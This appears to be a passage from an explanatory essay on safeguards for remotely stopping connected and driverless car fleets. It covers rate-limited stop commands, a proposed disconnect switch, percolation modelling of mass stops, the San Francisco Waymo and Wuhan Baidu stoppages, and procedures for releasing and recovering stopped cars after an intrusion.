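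Another safeguard is to stagger the stops. At 50 cars a minute, stopping 1,000 cars on the road takes 20 minutes. That is acceptable after an engineer finds a flaw nobody has exploited, but far too slow if an intruder is already steering cars towards people. The company could stop the affected cars immediately and the rest in stages, if it can tell which cars are affected.

The signing device can also limit how quickly commands go out. If it signs no more than 10 single-car commands a minute, whatever the server requests, an intruder who goes unnoticed for five minutes could stop 50 cars instead of all 1,000. Stopping cars faster would require the two-person command.

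Restricting where cars can stop would prevent some of the worst outcomes. Each car could store a list of tunnels, level crossings and hospital entrances, and drive past them before stopping. During an active attack on its controls, the car would ignore the list, because driving a few hundred metres more could be worse than stopping in a tunnel. The list also has to be protected from the intruder, who could otherwise add every safe stopping place to it.

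All these safeguards make a forged stop command less harmful by making a genuine one slower or less certain to work. How strict they should be depends on whether forged or genuine commands are more likely, and there is too little experience of attacks on fleets to estimate that. It seems safer to limit what the remote command can do and rely on the stop channel inside each car when a one-second delay would matter.

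### A switch that disconnects the car

The American campaign group Consumer Watchdog wanted the car's owner to decide instead. Its *Kill Switch*, published in 2019, called for a physical switch in every new car to disconnect it from the internet and other wide-area networks. The group put the cost at 50 cents a car, which comes to $8.5 million a year based on its figure of 17 million new cars a year in the United States.

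The group argued that millions of cars run the same software, so an attack that works on one can work on all of them, and that drivers had no way to disconnect their cars. It estimated that a fleet-wide attack at rush hour in large American cities could kill about 3,000 people. It wanted manufacturers to commit to the switch by the end of 2019 and, in later designs, to isolate the brakes and engine completely from anything connected to the internet.

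The figure of 3,000 deaths comes from a hypothetical scenario, and the group's report relied on unnamed industry engineers. The case for being able to disconnect cars doesn't depend on that figure, though. Sprint could block the Jeep attack from outside the car, but an attack that used several networks, or a route the car needed for other purposes, would be harder to block that way.

Disconnecting a car with a switch would not remove malicious software already dormant in it, a danger that *Kill Switch* itself describes. The disconnected car couldn't receive a repair over the air, and depending on the wiring, it may lose its automatic emergency call. Drivers would also have to learn of an attack in time and remember where the switch was.

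In a driverless taxi, a passenger who used the switch would cut the car off from the only people who could help. The stop channel could operate the switch instead, as the first step of the default sequence described earlier. The switch would then not depend on a person's judgement, and software in the entertainment system couldn't reconnect the car.

### What happens when many cars stop

Skanda Vivek and colleagues studied the effects of a mass stop in *Cyberphysical Risks of Hacked Internet-Connected Vehicles* (2019), the source of the Manhattan figures given earlier. They first simulated individual cars on a multilane road, where some cars suddenly stopped and the others tried to get around them. The result depended mainly on whether the stopped cars formed an unbroken line across all the lanes. This is a problem in percolation theory, the mathematics of whether a path exists through a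 partly blocked material, such as rock that water seeps through.

A simplified calculation shows how it works. Divide each lane into spaces one car long, and let *p* be the share of spaces that contain a stopped car. For a road with *L* lanes and *N* rows of spaces, the chance that at least one row is completely blocked is:

P(blocked) = 1 − (1 − p^L)^N

A stretch of 33 rows is about 250 metres long. If cars fill 60 per cent of the spaces and 10 per cent of those cars stop, *p* is 0.06. The chance of a blockage is then 87 per cent with one lane, 11 per cent with two and under 1 per cent with three. If 20 per cent stop, the chance with two lanes rises to 38 per cent. The true chances are higher, because a car can't squeeze between two stopped cars diagonally next to each other.

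Vivek and colleagues analysed a map of Manhattan's streets, treating each blocked street as a missing link. At rush hour, stopping about 10 per cent of all cars was enough to keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly. At about 20 per cent, the network broke into small, disconnected areas, so a driver could move around a few blocks but not across the city. These percentages are of all cars on the road, so if only 40 per cent had an internet connection, an attacker would have to stop half of the connected cars to reach 20 per cent.

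In the model, cars stop at random places and nobody pushes them out of the way. Two real stoppages show that stopping a whole driverless fleet could do more than a little harm, even though the fleet makes up a much smaller share of traffic than the model's thresholds.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo said its cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and so many requests arrived at once that some cars waited for an answer. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it the next day.

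An industry insider quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) described the San Francisco cars as following a minimal risk strategy. Waymo's account suggests a different weakness, which is that remote assistance runs short when every car needs it at once. An intruder could try to cause the same shortage by making many cars request help.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on main roads across Wuhan. 凤凰网 puts the number at about 80 to 100, while the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu gives at least 100. 凤凰网 also reports that several drivers behind the stopped cars ran into them, and that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. The police said nobody was injured.

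The emergency button didn't help everyone. One passenger saw a message on the screen that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. According to FintecDaily, this passenger pressed the button, reached customer service and learned that the network had failed, then opened the door and walked away. Leaving the car was possible on an ordinary street but would have been dangerous on an elevated road.

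According to 凤凰网, the cars stopped where they were because they lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers. This fits what customer service told the passenger, but it is not an official finding. The police's preliminary explanation was a system failure, and Baidu had not published a detailed cause by early September.

None of these accounts describes an intrusion in either city, but the stoppages are still good evidence of what a forged stop command could do. In Wuhan, about 100 cars were enough to cause severe congestion, far fewer than a random-stop model would require, because they stood on busy ring roads where the cars behind had little room to pass. If the lost connection was the cause, a single failure outside the cars stopped them all. An attacker could do the same by breaking the link to cars that are programmed to stop whenever it fails.

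### Releasing a stopped car

After a remote stop, someone has to decide when the car may move again. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) found that regulations and most research leave out this stage. The EU rules let a car leave its stopped state only after its own checks, a human operator or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. ISO's standard always requires a human to be involved. Kröger and Brettin found no rules for removing a car that can't be fixed on the spot.

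They list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, from flash ice to passengers interfering with the car, but mention cyberattacks only as a cause of failure in traffic management. The list omits the case where the car's self-check is unreliable. If an intruder has changed the self-check software, the car may report no fault. After an intrusion, the evidence therefore has to come from equipment outside the car.

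A technician should copy the car's memory and message logs before restarting anything, because a restart can erase a malicious program and the evidence of how it got in. If the car has stopped somewhere dangerous, such as the middle lane of a motorway, moving it comes first. GlobalAutoRegs lists work on what a driving system should record and report after the car has stopped. A UN group plans to propose rules in April 2027 that would address whether crash recorders' data survive.

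Next, the technician reinstalls the software from a signed copy and uses a separate computer to check the result against the manufacturer's hashes. The technician has to do this for every unit the intruder could have reached, since the entertainment system may still hold the program that attacked the brakes. The company should also replace the car's cryptographic keys and close the route the intruder used. Otherwise the intruder can return as soon as the car reconnects.

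The last step is to withdraw the termination command. This step should be protected at least as well as sending the command, because an intruder who could withdraw it could put a hacked car back on the road.

The car often has to move before all this is finished. For an ordinary fault, Kröger and Brettin describe a choice between leaving the car where it is, returning it to traffic, and "limping" to a safer place at reduced performance. They see strong reasons to try to move a car stopped in a motorway lane to the shoulder. But the remote operator may lose the link halfway, a faulty car may swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers don't expect a stationary car to start moving. In some cases both staying and moving carry an unacceptable risk.

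Countries differ on who may move a stopped car. In Germany, a remote operator checks the manoeuvres that the car proposes and accepts one, or suggests another if the car sends a request. In Switzerland, if the driving system can't leave the stopped state by itself, only a person at the scene may move the car. The Swiss rule is slower but suits a hacked car better, because a remote operator has to trust both the link and the pictures from the car's cameras.

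Kröger and Brettin worked through five causes with small groups of experts, asking a series of yes-or-no questions about what could happen next. They concluded that the operator's task is hard enough to make errors likely, particularly when an operator suddenly has to understand an unfamiliar scene after hours of watching uneventful screens. They did not measure how often operators make mistakes.

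A recovery lorry is usually the safer choice for a hacked car. The crew should carry the motorway car with all its wheels off the road, because turning the driven wheels would make its permanent-magnet motor generate a voltage. If the parking brake won't release, they can put small wheeled platforms under the locked wheels. The police may need to close the lane until the lorry arrives.

Recovering a whole fleet takes much longer than recovering one car. Kröger and Brettin, who studied only private cars, note that a hard shoulder may not have room for several stopped vehicles. Recovery crews would also be scarce. If 1,000 cars needed a recovery lorry and a city had 20, each taking an hour per car, the last car would wait about 50 hours. People would have to drive most of the cars away, either remotely or on site, so the company needs a quick way to prove which cars the intruder never reached.

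China's authorities allowed driverless taxis again in July 2026 after suspending permission for several months, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). Some of Baidu's cars returned to Wuhan in August, starting in outlying districts with simpler traffic. Starting with a few cars on quiet roads would be just as sensible after an intrusion, because if the repair missed something, the next stoppage would involve fewer cars.
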